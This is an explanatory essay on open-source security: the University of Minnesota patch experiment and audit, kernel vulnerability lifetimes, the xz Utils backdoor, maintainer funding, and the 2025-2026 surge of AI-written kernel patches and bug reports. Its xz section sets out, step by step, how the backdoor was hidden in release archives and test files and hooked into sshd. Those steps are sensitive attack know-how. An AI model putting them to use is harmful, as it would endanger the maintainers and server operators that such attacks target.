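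In the same comments, a defender of the study compared it to the fake phishing emails employers send to test staff. Another reader replied that somebody senior authorises those tests and that employees have usually agreed to terms allowing them. The reply is persuasive, because Wu and Lu could have asked a few senior kernel developers for permission and still surprised the reviewers, though volunteers have not agreed to such tests in the way employees have.

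The ban came months later, in April 2021, after Kroah-Hartman received poor-quality patches from the same research group and mistook them for another experiment. They came from a separate project on automatically identifying bugs that other patches had introduced, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. Kroah-Hartman banned the whole university from contributing and proposed to reverse 190 of its earlier changes, which he described as submitted in "bad faith". Pavel Machek (2021), another kernel developer, objected that nobody had deceived the maintainers in 2021 and asked whether the maintainers owed the researchers an apology. Kees Cook of the advisory board conceded to Machek that the wording could have been clearer.

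The researchers apologised on 24 April for wasting the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission". The Linux Foundation had demanded that they disclose every test patch and withdraw the paper, and they did both.

Some people thought Kroah-Hartman had overreached, including an LWN reader who argued that he should not have the power to ban a university and should not speak for every maintainer. But his authority depended on other maintainers' willingness to follow him. The university also kept its rights under the kernel's licence, and lost only the chance to have its patches considered.

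### What three patches and 435 commits can show

The board concluded that the kernel's patch review had "worked as intended", according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. Wu and Lu had concluded almost the opposite from the same patches, but there are too few patches to support either conclusion.

If each such patch independently had a 63% chance of getting through, maintainers would still stop three in a row about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, three rejections are therefore compatible with a process that fails most of the time. Still assuming independence, the board would have needed about 59 rejections in a row to be equally confident that fewer than 5% get through.

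The same calculation also weakens Wu and Lu's case. Even if maintainers had been about to accept all three patches, the true acceptance rate could have been as low as 37%. These calculations also assume a random sample, and Derek Jones, who studies software engineering data, suspects that the three patches were chosen for convenience.

If Wu and Lu only wanted to show that an attack was possible, one success would have been enough, but no flawed patch got past the first maintainer. The experiment therefore never tested linux-next, the release candidates or Torvalds. It also tested only patches from strangers, whom reviewers have more reason to watch than a colleague of ten years.

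The audit is much better evidence, though nobody designed it as an experiment. More than 80 developers helped to re-examine the university's earlier work, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the board's figures for 435 commits, as programmers call changes recorded in the code's history:

| Verdict | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Faulty, and still needing repair | 39 |
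| Faulty, but already repaired by later changes | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

Reviewers had therefore accepted at least 64 faulty commits, about one in seven, from people who were apparently trying to help. Jason Gunthorpe (2021), a kernel maintainer, wrote that such results were "as expected" from people who look for bugs with automated tools, because they often lack detailed knowledge of the kernel and can rarely test their patches. He may be right, in which case a smaller share of other contributors' commits would be faulty. Many of the faults may also not have affected security. Still, a reviewer who misses an honest mistake could miss the same mistake made on purpose. Wu and Lu's conclusion was probably correct, and they could have supported it better by studying old commits, without deceiving anybody.

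The maintainers could undo the damage, but doing so took extra review work. Of the 190 proposed reversals, Kroah-Hartman dropped those where reviewers found the original change valid, and TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that he reversed 37 in the end. Reversing all 190 without review would have brought back the bugs that the good patches had fixed.

The audit also depended on knowing who had sent each patch. The university confirmed the board's findings in *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), but pointed out that the board had missed four patches a visiting student had sent from a Gmail address. A sign-off helps auditors find a contributor's work only if they can recognise the name and address.

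The board advised the university to have an experienced developer check its patches before sending them, and proposed a guide for researchers who want to work with the kernel community. Both measures help with well-meaning contributors, but an attacker would ignore them.

### How long accidental flaws survive

When kernel developers fix a flaw, they often name the commit that introduced it in the message accompanying the fix. Researchers can use the dates of the two commits to calculate how long the flaw lasted. The newest such figures come from *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which used kernel fixes listed in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Only 2.8% of the vulnerabilities lasted less than a month, and 28% lasted more than five years. The paper also cites an earlier study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, which found a median lifetime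 of 1,363.5 days, about 3.7 years.

Przymus and colleagues found an even longer median. They used CVEs, which are public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. The kernel project has issued its own CVEs since February 2024. They counted each flaw once for every long-term branch it affected, and the oldest branches are the slowest to get fixes. Jenny Guanni Qu's post on a venture fund's blog, *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (2026), counted bugs of every kind, most of which are no use to an attacker.

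| Study | What it counts | Median time to a fix | Lasting over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Vulnerabilities in the national database | Between one and five years | 28% |
| Przymus and colleagues | 6,464 CVEs, counted per branch | 5.4 years | More than half |
| Qu | About 125,000 bugs of all kinds | 0.7 years | 13.5% |

All the starting dates are approximate. For example, many flaws appear to date from 16 April 2005 only because Torvalds moved the code to a new system that day without its history, so these flaws are older than they look. Flaws that nobody has found yet are missing.

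Qu also reports that developers found none of the bugs from 2010 within a year of their introduction, but 69% of those from 2022. She credits better testing tools, among other causes. Part of the apparent improvement must come from how developers recorded fixes. Her count depends on a standard "Fixes:" line that they adopted only around 2013, so a bug introduced and fixed in 2010 would rarely appear in her data.

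Most of the years of delay in the table pass before anyone notices the flaw. Przymus and colleagues write that developers typically fix a confirmed vulnerability within hours or days, and half of the fixes they studied added no more than four lines. Bugs that syzbot reports typically take one or two months to fix, according to Bai and colleagues. A fix can also be wrong. At least 4.1% of the fixes that Bai and colleagues examined corrected another fix in the same collection, and *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that developers usually discovered an incomplete security fix after 50 to 200 days.

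These results fit Torvalds's correction to Eric Raymond, that finding a problem is harder than understanding it, better than they fit Raymond's slogan about eyeballs. Qu describes a bug in the kernel's network filtering that went unfixed for 19 years, although anyone could read the code. Triggering it meant running one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes on a machine short of memory, so many people could have read the faulty lines without noticing anything wrong.

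Attention to kernel bugs is also uneven. Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?*, a companion to Qu's post, lists the ten people who fixed the most bugs, who together account for about 9% of the total. The top two fixed more than 2,700 each. Bugs in graphics drivers lasted 1.4 years on average, compared with 4.2 years for bugs in drivers for CAN, a network used in cars. Qu thinks the difference comes from testing, since developers have automated tools dedicated to graphics code and test the rarer protocols less. Publishing the code let all these people examine it, but their tools, employers and interests determined which parts they examined. Automated tools now find bugs faster than maintainers can deal with them, and AI has added a large volume of reports and patches.

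Careful review before release does not catch every vulnerability. Przymus and colleagues inspected 23 large commits that had introduced vulnerabilities and judged that most were competent, reviewed work whose problems appeared only in unusual conditions.

None of these studies compares Linux with a closed kernel, because outsiders cannot read a closed kernel's history. A flaw in Windows might last just as long, or longer. The figures therefore cannot show whether openness shortens the life of a vulnerability, but they do show that publishing code is not enough to expose its flaws quickly.

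## The xz Utils backdoor of 2024

The Minnesota experiment tested only patches from strangers, but a more patient attacker could first become a trusted colleague. Someone using the name Jia Tan did this at xz Utils, a small compression project that nearly every Linux system includes. After two years of useful work, Jia Tan published two releases containing a backdoor that could have given its owner control of a great many servers. Red Hat assigned the backdoor the identifier CVE-2024-3094. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) gives its severity score as 10.0, the highest possible.

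### From a compression library to the login service

xz makes files smaller. Lasse Collin, who lives in Finland, designed its format with others between 2005 and 2008, and programmers use it to compress software packages and Linux kernel images. Other programs can use the same code through liblzma, a library, which is a collection of code that programs load instead of writing their own. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

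The attacker wanted to get into OpenSSH, the software administrators use to log in to remote servers. Its server program, sshd, has full control of the machine and accepts connections from people who have not yet logged in. Linux distributions package the kernel with other software into a complete operating system. OpenSSH's developers do not use liblzma, but several distributions, including Debian and Fedora, modify sshd so that it can report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The modified sshd loads a library called libsystemd, which in turn loaded liblzma. Code from a hobby project therefore ran inside the login service, although neither Collin nor the OpenSSH developers had arranged it.

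*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) suggests that the attacker probably chose xz because of this chain of dependencies. The project was also an easy target because it had only one developer and about ten active people in its chat channel.

### How Jia Tan gained control

Jia Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, was harmless. The second fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, a technique that people now recommend as a defence against attacks like this one. Both patches appear in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which reconstructs the campaign from public emails and code changes. According to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), in 2021 Jia Tan also replaced a function in another project, libarchive, with a less secure one, and nobody noticed.

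In April 2022 someone calling himself Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's patches, although Collin had already accepted four. Someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised and said his resources were too limited. When Kumar wrote that the project needed a new maintainer, Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

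Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in data breaches. The attacker or accomplices probably invented the complainers to wear Collin down.

Jia Tan then acquired authority step by step:

- By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan could add code directly to the repository. The Intercept (2024) notes that a co-maintainer needed nobody's approval to do so.
- In March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time, and arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automatic testing service.
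- In June "Hans Jansen", another name with no history, sent a speed improvement that Collin accepted. It later gave the backdoor a place to attach itself.
- In July Jia Tan turned that feature off in Google's tests, giving a plausible technical reason.
- In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to a service that Collin did not control.

The kernel has several layers of approval, but at xz no one else stood in the way once Collin trusted Jia Tan.

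Jia Tan added the hidden code on 23 February 2024 and published version 5.6.0 the next day. Red Hat's distributions soon showed memory errors at the backdoor's entry point, so Jia Tan passed them off as an ordinary bug and released a corrected backdoor in version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Jia Tan also lobbied Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new versions, while Jansen lobbied Debian. On 20 March Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the xz code inside the Linux kernel, though nothing suggests that Collin knew about the attack.

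### Why the repository looked clean

Anyone could inspect the xz repository, where every change to the source code is on record. Many distributions, however, built xz from a release archive, a single file that the maintainer prepares. Such archives usually contain some extra build files that are not in the repository, so a difference between the two does not look suspicious. The attack depended on this difference:

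1. Jia Tan put the backdoor, in scrambled form, into two files in the repository that looked like test data. The project had warned for years that many of its test files had no readable source.
2. The release archive, but not the repository, included an altered build script. It unpacked hidden instructions from the test files.
3. Those instructions checked that someone was building a Debian or Fedora-style package for an ordinary 64-bit Linux machine. If so, they added the backdoor to liblzma. Anyone who compiled xz by hand to investigate would probably have got a clean copy.
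4. When sshd started, it loaded liblzma. The backdoor then redirected a function that sshd uses to check login keys.
5. The attacker could now connect with a specially prepared certificate. The backdoor would take a command from the certificate and run it with full control of the machine, before any login.

The backdoor ran only commands signed with the attacker's private key. It therefore satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle, so researchers could publish exactly how it worked without enabling other criminals to use it.

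Collin, writing under his username, confirms in *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024) that the triggering code was never in the repository. He left the test files in the repository's history because they are harmless without the trigger. Someone who had read all the readable code in the repository would therefore have missed the backdoor.

### How Andres Freund found it

In March 2024, Andres Freund, who develops the database PostgreSQL at Microsoft, was running small speed tests on a Debian machine when he noticed that sshd was using a surprising amount of processing power. He measured a failed login at 0.299 seconds before the xz update and 0.807 seconds after it (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). The extra half-second came from the backdoor's search through memory for the functions it needed. He also remembered errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks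 how programs use memory.

Freund traced these symptoms to liblzma. He first suspected Debian's package, but then found that xz's own release archive contained a line that was missing from the repository. To see how the backdoor worked, he recorded the processor's activity with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two recordings diverged. He warned Debian and a private list of distributions on 28 March and told the public the next day. By then the programmer Florian Weimer had isolated the injected code, and another programmer, Vegard Nossum, had written a script to check whether a machine was likely to be vulnerable.

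Debian had shipped the backdoor in its unstable branch since 26 February and in its testing branch since 5 March. Red Hat found it in Fedora Rawhide, the development version, and in the Fedora 40 beta. Linux Compatible also lists warnings from Kali, Arch and Gentoo. Arch and Gentoo had packaged the new releases, but their versions of sshd do not load libsystemd, so the attacker could not have used this route. The Dutch site Tweakers reports in *5 vragen over de malware in compressietool xz* that Homebrew, a package manager for Macs, also had 5.6.1, and that no major distribution had put either version into a stable release.

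Debian returned to older code on the day of Freund's warning and later rebuilt its build machines in case the backdoor had spread. Collin took back sole control, reviewed each of Jia Tan's contributions, and published a clean version, 5.6.2, on 29 May. FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in ‘Half a Second’* (2026) reports that nobody has identified Jia Tan or confirmed widespread use of the backdoor.

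### Openness or luck

Open code made Freund's investigation much easier. He had no connection with xz, yet he could compare its archive with its repository, read the build script and publish what he found without asking anyone's permission. Other people could check his work immediately.

But Freund's first clue was a slow login, which he could also have noticed in a closed program. The first archive containing the backdoor had been public for 33 days when he raised the alarm, and nobody had reported the altered script. The security company Akamai, in *XZ Utilsバックドア* (2024), calls the discovery lucky and asks how long the backdoor would have stayed active without one curious engineer. It also asks whether the same thing has happened before without anyone noticing, which no one can determine by counting the backdoors that have been found.

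"Luck" is a little too strong, because the attack was already running into other problems. Memory errors at Red Hat had forced one hurried release. On 5 March, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies, systemd's developers accepted a change that stopped libsystemd from loading liblzma. This would have closed the attack's route in later versions, though distributions using an older systemd would still have been exposed. The proposal was public, so the attacker could have seen the change coming, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont suspects that it made Jia Tan hurry.

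Openness also helped the attacker get in. Anyone could send patches to xz under an invented name, and readers of the mailing list could see that Collin was struggling. But the open-source licence did not require Collin to share authority over releases. He did so because he needed help and Jia Tan offered it. A company can also hire an impostor, but it would normally meet the new employee and have a second person who could object. xz's main weakness was that it depended on one exhausted volunteer, with nobody to check his choice of successor. Publishing the code helped people diagnose the backdoor quickly but did little to prevent it.

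The SolarWinds attack of 2020 shows that closed products can fail similarly. Attackers broke into the company's build system and added a backdoor to updates for Orion, its network-monitoring product. SolarWinds signed the updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed them, including US government departments. These updates circulated for about nine months before the security company FireEye, investigating a break-in at its own network, traced the break-in to Orion. In both attacks, an outsider noticed strange behaviour and worked back to the cause, but FireEye had to take apart a compiled program, whereas Freund could read the build script. *Closing the Chain* (2025) catalogues the techniques used in both attacks and lists 35 for xz alone. The xz attack ended much sooner and apparently without victims, but this was partly because distributions try new versions on testers first, a practice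 that a closed company could copy. Two incidents are too few to show which kind of software is safer.

### Checking releases

Reproducible builds are the best-known technical answer. If independent people compile the same source in the same way and get a binary identical to the published one, they can be confident that the published binary came from that source. Debian could reproduce 95.2% of its packages for one version and Arch 75.8%, according to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025), though no large distribution yet required packages to be reproducible. The figures date from November 2023, before the attack, so they cannot show whether it affected reproducibility.

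Reproducible builds would not have been enough to expose the xz backdoor. Two people compiling the compromised archive would have produced matching compromised libraries and found nothing wrong. The builds being compared have to start from the repository. Arch switched its xz package to building from the repository on the day of Freund's first warning, and the operating system Haiku did the same two days later. Collin also decided to put fewer generated files in his archives, as he explains in his review notes on Tukaani, the project's website.

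Identifying the right source code for a package can be difficult. *No Snake Oil* (2026) compared two tools that rebuild published Python packages. Of roughly 5,070 releases that both could rebuild, the tools identified different repositories or different exact versions of the code for 186, or 3.7%. Some of these differences were innocent and arose because a project had moved.

Release signing has a similar limit, because a digital signature shows only who prepared a file and that nobody has changed it since. Jia Tan signed both backdoored archives with a genuine key, so the signatures were valid. Signatures helped during the clean-up, when Collin could tell users that he had prepared every archive that carried his signature.

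*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people review each component so that no one has to trust a single maintainer. Requiring Collin to approve each release might have helped if he had the energy to review it. Allowing anyone to be the second reviewer would have been weaker, because Hans Jansen could have volunteered for the role.

Software can do part of the comparison. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers compiled xz 5.6.0 and an earlier version and asked AI models to describe the differences. GPT-5 judged the changes malicious, but the smaller GPT-5 mini, working from its own descriptions, judged them harmless. GPT-5's result is promising, but the backdoor was already famous, so the models may have learned about it in training.

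Daniel Stenberg, who started the data-transfer tool curl, describes his project's precautions in *Don't trust, verify* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). They include outside audits and two-factor login for everyone who can change the code, and outsiders can check that curl follows them. He urges users to require the same of everything they depend on. curl can meet that standard because companies pay Stenberg to work on it full time, but for a lone volunteer it would mean more unpaid work.

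### Who gets the money

Collin's situation is common. Open Source Security (2025) reports that about 7 million of the 11.8 million projects in one large index have a single maintainer, and that the number is unknown for another 4 million. Many of these must have hardly any users. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, the kernel maintainer, told IT Brew for *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026) that even the 500 most used projects usually have between one and five developers. In a survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, 58% of maintainers had quit or considered quitting.

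Governments and companies now put more money into this work. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency runs the largest public programme, the Sovereign Tech Fund, which had invested €37.3 million by spring 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Germany launches program to bring open source maintainers into standards bodies*. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. Its Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and Alpha-Omega, which pays for audits and security engineers, will manage the money. Shared equally among Kroah-Hartman's 500 projects, it would come to $25,000 each. He warned that grants alone would not solve the immediate problem, a flood of security reports from AI tools.

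*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) provides the best evidence on what such money achieves, though its author was evaluating her own employer, the Sovereign Tech Agency. She compared four funded projects with a weighted mix of similar unfunded ones to estimate what would have happened without the money. Help Net Security's *What public money does to open-source projects* (2026) reports that commits rose by about 144% above that estimate, with wide margins of error. The numbers of contributors, releases and resolved issues did not rise significantly. The money bought more work from existing maintainers, which is valuable, but xz also needed a second trustworthy maintainer.

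Her four projects included curl and Python's main package index, both far bigger than xz. The fund's contracts start at €50,000, which is a lot of work for a volunteer with another job to promise and account for.

An October 2026 count of 23 widely used projects suggests that the smallest still get little. A Reddit user downloaded their histories and counted everyone who had made at least ten changes in the past year. Eleven projects had only one or two such people, as Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* reports. The 23 are not a random sample, but the differences among them are large:

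| Project | Regular contributors | Funding found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, encryption for websites | 32 | €405,888 |
| curl | 11 | €195,000 from the Sovereign Tech Agency, plus about $89,700 a year in donations |
| Time zone database | 2 | None |
| sudo, administrator access | 1 | About $61,700 a year in donations |
| xz | 1 | None |

OpenSSL was once in much the same position as xz, with about $2,000 a year in donations and one full-time worker. In 2014, a flaw called Heartbleed exposed passwords on a large share of the web's secure servers. Technology companies gave $5.4 million within two months, and OpenSSL's regular contributors rose from six to fourteen within a year. The count found no comparable money for xz, but it did not cover Liberapay, the donation service Collin joined in January 2025, so he may receive something. Sam James became a supporting maintainer, as Larabel (2024)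 reported in *XZ 5.6.2 Released With The Frightening Backdoor Removed*, but Collin still wrote 97% of the changes in 2025.

Linux Stans attributes part of the gap to how funders work. The Sovereign Tech Agency and Alpha-Omega, which gave out nearly $6 million in 2025, pay organisations that can apply for grants and report on them. The sudo project has no large organisation behind it, and its donations grew after a news site covered its maintainer's public appeal for a sponsor.

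The European Union has placed legal duties on some organisations that support open projects, and is now considering funding as well. Open Future's *Digital Commons EDIC announces leadership and initial projects* (2026) reports that a group of member states will pilot a European Sovereign Tech Fund. *How the EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package* (Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu, 2026) describes a separate proposal for a European maintenance fund. The pilot might reach projects like xz, because its organisers are not waiting for maintainers to apply. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, open until 30 November 2026, lets anyone name up to three important projects and describe their difficulties, although the agency does not promise to fund them.

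## AI-written patches and AI-found bugs in the Linux kernel, 2025–2026

The flood of AI security reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman described for small projects has also reached the kernel. People can produce patches and bug reports quickly with AI tools, but a maintainer still has to check each one. During 2025 and 2026, the maintainers wrote a rule on disclosing AI help, then agreed to drop it, and changed how they handle security flaws.

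### What the CVE count measures

On 28 August 2026 Kroah-Hartman published a chart of the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release. Versions 6.9 to 6.19 averaged about 500, but the number passed 1,000 in 7.0 and 1,500 in 7.2, according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). With a release every nine or ten weeks, 1,500 per release is more than 20 a day. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) reported that version 7.3 could exceed 2,000.

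These are flaws that developers fixed during the cycle, many of them years old. When asked, Kroah-Hartman confirmed that the new version had not introduced them. He hinted at how they were found by joking that some random tools seemed to have become a little better at finding bugs. According to four CVE records, AI-assisted analysis found bugs in an Intel graphics driver, which Intel's security staff then confirmed.

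The number of Linux CVEs is a poor measure of danger because the kernel project assigns them so freely. Developers who fix a kernel bug often cannot tell whether attackers could exploit it, and they do not know how each phone, router or factory controller uses the code, so they assign a CVE to almost any fix that might affect security. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* (2026) lists 2,308 CVEs for Linux in the first half of 2026, against 843 for Microsoft and 284 for Apple. Kroah-Hartman says that Microsoft, Apple and others report only the issues they rate "high". Microsoft's count would rise if it adopted the kernel's practice, even though its products would be no less safe.

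A high count is still a burden for anyone who has to decide which fixes to install. On 19 and 20 July 2026 the kernel developers published 432 CVEs in two days. Jan Schaumann of Akamai, quoted in Root.cz's *Vývojáři linuxového jádra přidělili 432 CVE během dvou dnů* (2026), described three ways in which organisations cope:

- They install the newest kernel at fixed intervals, which few large organisations do.
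- They assess every CVE separately, which has long been unmanageable.
- They ignore the stream until something serious happens, which most of them do. This worked when emergencies came a few times a year, but not when they come in weekly batches.

Schaumann thinks automation may be the only option left, though he doubts that asking a language model to rank the fixes would help much if it picks out a dozen today and 25 more tomorrow. Only the first of his three approaches gets the full benefit of AI bug-hunting, because a fix protects only the people who install it.

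### More submissions than reviewers can read

Reports to the kernel's private security list rose at least tenfold, from two or three a week in about 2024 to five to ten a day by March 2026. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel developer, gave the weekly and daily figures, which appear in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Most of the reports were sound, so the maintainers could not simply discard them.

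Patches have increased too. In May 2026 Torvalds told a conference that the last two releases had contained about 20% more commits than earlier ones, according to OpenNET's *Благодаря AI для включения в ядро Linux стали присылать на 20% больше* (2026). He called the bug reports a short-term pain with a long-term benefit, because a bug found and fixed is better than one nobody has noticed. He added that the reports can lead to burnout in small teams and lone maintainers, especially when the sender has checked nothing and cannot answer questions.

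Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, handled 648 patches for version 7.3. He estimated that between a third and a half of them were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications that AI had prompted, though he was judging by appearances. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote.

Maintainers have responded partly by deleting old code. Drivers for hardware from the 1990s used to need little attention because hardly anyone ran them, but AI tools now find flaws in them that someone has to investigate. In April 2026 the developer Andrew Lunn proposed removing nearly 28,000 lines of old networking code. The maintainer of FreeVxFS, a driver for an old type of file system, said before its removal that it had become mostly fodder for automated bug checkers. People who still own the old hardware would have to maintain the deleted code themselves.

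In November 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes, a leading reviewer of the Linux kernel's memory-management code, gave up part of that work, including the core code. He told the kernel community that he had first seen "slop", meaning careless AI output, once in a while, then every week, then every few days, until it was "pretty much half of what I see, if not more", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. He kept his other duties and promised to help occasionally. A month earlier he had complained that 1,000 such submissions were going to two or three people. The kernel has far more maintainers than xz did, but a single subsystem may have only a few people who understand it well enough to review changes.

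### The rise and fall of the Assisted-by tag

The dispute over AI-written patches began in 2025. That June, Sasha Levin, one of the two maintainers of the stable branches, gave a talk about using a language model to generate a kernel patch. LWN attributed that summer's debate largely to its own report of the talk. Maintainers discussed a policy at their annual summit in Tokyo, and on 23 December Levin, posting as sashal (2025) in *docs*, proposed written guidance based on what they had agreed.

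It reached the kernel's documentation in early 2026 and contained four main rules, according to Linux Stans (2026):

- AI agents must never add a "Signed-off-by" line.
- The person submitting a patch reviews all the AI-generated code and signs off on it.
- The code must be compatible with the kernel's licence.
- A patch made with AI help carries an "Assisted-by" line.

AI agents are not allowed to sign off on patches because a program cannot make the legal promise that a sign-off contains, or be held responsible for breaking it. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) explains that the human is responsible for legal problems as well as faulty code. Assigning responsibility does little to prevent copyright problems, because a contributor usually cannot tell whether a model has reproduced somebody else's code from its training data.

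Contributors were slow to use the tag. LWN counted 31 tagged commits in version 7.0, and 105 among more than 12,000 waiting for the next version. *AI in Linux*, by the programmer DeVault (2026), reports just over 1,200 tagged commits between September 2025 and 23 July 2026. For version 7.3, LWN counted 1,884 tagged changesets out of 18,533, or about 10%.

Most maintainers who commented thought that far more than 10% of the work involved AI. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors used it. The two figures are not comparable, because someone who uses AI for one patch may write the next ten without it. But the gap is so wide that a missing tag is almost no evidence that a patch was written without AI. Some contributors left the tag off because they had not read the rule, and others because they feared a backlash.

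In July Jeff Layton of Red Hat proposed removing the tag. He argued that not everyone complied, that the tag gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the data was for. In that month's discussion, Jori Koolstra suggested that reviewers need to know what a contributor used the model to do (quoted in Stoakes, 2026, *coding-assistants*). This information could go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

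About 30 maintainers met in Prague on 8 October 2026 and agreed to drop the tag. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, told them to enforce the requirement or abandon it. The next day, Levin posted a patch to delete the tag from the documentation. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reported in mid-October that Kroah-Hartman, who had wanted to keep the tag, now supported removing it. No one had merged Levin's patch by then. People still have to sign off on their work, and the maintainers suggested they use the cover letter to explain how they made it.

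### Torvalds and his critics

Torvalds had doubted since January that documentation could stop AI slop, because the people who submit it do not label it. At the summit he added that many contributors seemed ashamed of using AI and that a compulsory tag might scare them away from useful tools. His main argument is that kernel developers should care whether contributors understand their code, whatever tools they used to write it.

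Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer who runs the company Ideas on Board, objected to removing the tag without a replacement. He feared that contributors would resist maintainers' questions about AI. He argued that a written policy makes the project's expectations clear and has value even if some contributors cheat. Torvalds replied on 13 October with a parody in which contributors had to give up compilers and write in assembler, the language closest to machine code, to prove that they understood the processor.

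The parody overlooks that maintainers have to read all the language model output a contributor sends them. Nobody has to read a compiler's output, because contributors who use one send the source code. It is reasonable for a reviewer to want to know whether the sender wrote the code line by line or generated it in a minute. When another maintainer half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag, Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whose patches deserved his time.

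Pinchart is also right that a rule can be useful even if it cannot be enforced. Maintainers cannot verify sign-offs either, and nobody proposes to abolish them. But a false sign-off is a false legal statement, whereas someone who omitted an Assisted-by line risked almost nothing.

A complete record of AI-assisted patches would also have helped with later repairs, as records did in the audit of the University of Minnesota's patches. If a popular AI model turned out to make the same subtle mistake repeatedly, maintainers could use a reliable tag to find its patches. With most AI-assisted work unlabelled, they would miss many of them.

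The developer Lyude Paul gave a different reason for written limits in a message that Corbet recommended to his followers. Some employers press their staff to use AI, and guidelines that require more than taking responsibility for one's code may be the only way these employees can refuse to use it carelessly without getting into trouble at work. Torvalds's principle gives them little protection, since an employer can always claim that its staff understand the code.

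In July, Torvalds told people who object to AI that they could fork the kernel or walk away, but in practice he has less control over tools than that suggests. Kroah-Hartman barred AI-generated patches, except for genuine security fixes, from the staging area, where drivers stay until they meet the kernel's standards. This is close to the kind of rule Torvalds rejected, and it applies because Kroah-Hartman maintains that area and decides what to accept.

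Torvalds blames the overload on contributors who know neither the kernel nor their tools. He advises maintainers to give them low priority and thinks it should become harder for newcomers to contribute. Version 7.3 had nearly 800 first-time contributors. A student with a good fix for her Wi-Fi driver might now wait much longer for a reply, and the kernel needs some students like her to become reviewers later.

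### New rules for reporting security bugs

According to OpenNET's *Модель угроз и особенности оценки уязвимостей в ядре Linux*, several serious kernel flaws became public in spring 2026 before fixes were ready, and people used AI to produce working attacks almost immediately. Brown (2026) names four in *Zack's Kernel News*, including Copy Fail and Dirty Frag. In May Torvalds accepted new reporting rules that Tarreau had prepared. Tarreau then reorganised and extended them in 14 patches, which Torvalds merged in November.

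The private security list is now for urgent bugs. An attacker must be able to exploit the bug easily, gain something that a correctly configured system should not allow, and threaten many users. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* describes how the guide treats other cases:

| Bug | Report | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent and easy to exploit, found without AI | Private | Private for a limited time, usually seven days at most |
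| Found with AI help | Private, with a pointer to the public fix | Public from the start, without details of how to exploit the bug |
| Outside the kernel's definition of a security problem | Usual process, with exploit details private if users could be at risk | Public |
| In a file that nobody has changed for a year and only one person maintains | No private report needed | Public |

Anyone unsure whether a bug is urgent should report it privately. The definition of a security problem includes, for example, one user reading another's private files, but not harm that is possible only because an administrator chose an unsafe setting.

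Every report must be in plain text, give the exact kernel version, describe the bug and its effects, identify what triggers it and include a reproducer (code or steps that make the bug appear). People who used AI must test the reproducer and any proposed fix, and state only facts that others can verify. If a tool cannot produce a working reproducer, maintainers should seriously doubt that the bug exists. First-time reporters send one report and wait for approval of its format before sending more. Maintainers will usually drop a report if its author doesn't answer their questions within seven days.

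These requirements make a careless report slower to prepare and quicker to reject. They should help even if senders ignore the guide, because Tarreau noticed in May that the AI tools that write the reports seemed to be reading it.

### Whether an embargo still protects anyone

Keeping a flaw secret helps users only if attackers do not already know about it. According to the guide, this condition no longer holds for AI-found bugs. Many people run similar tools on the same public code, and the security team receives reports of the same bugs from several of them, often on the same day. If several researchers find a bug at the same time, criminals have probably found it too. Secrecy then "would protect nobody" and would delay the fix.

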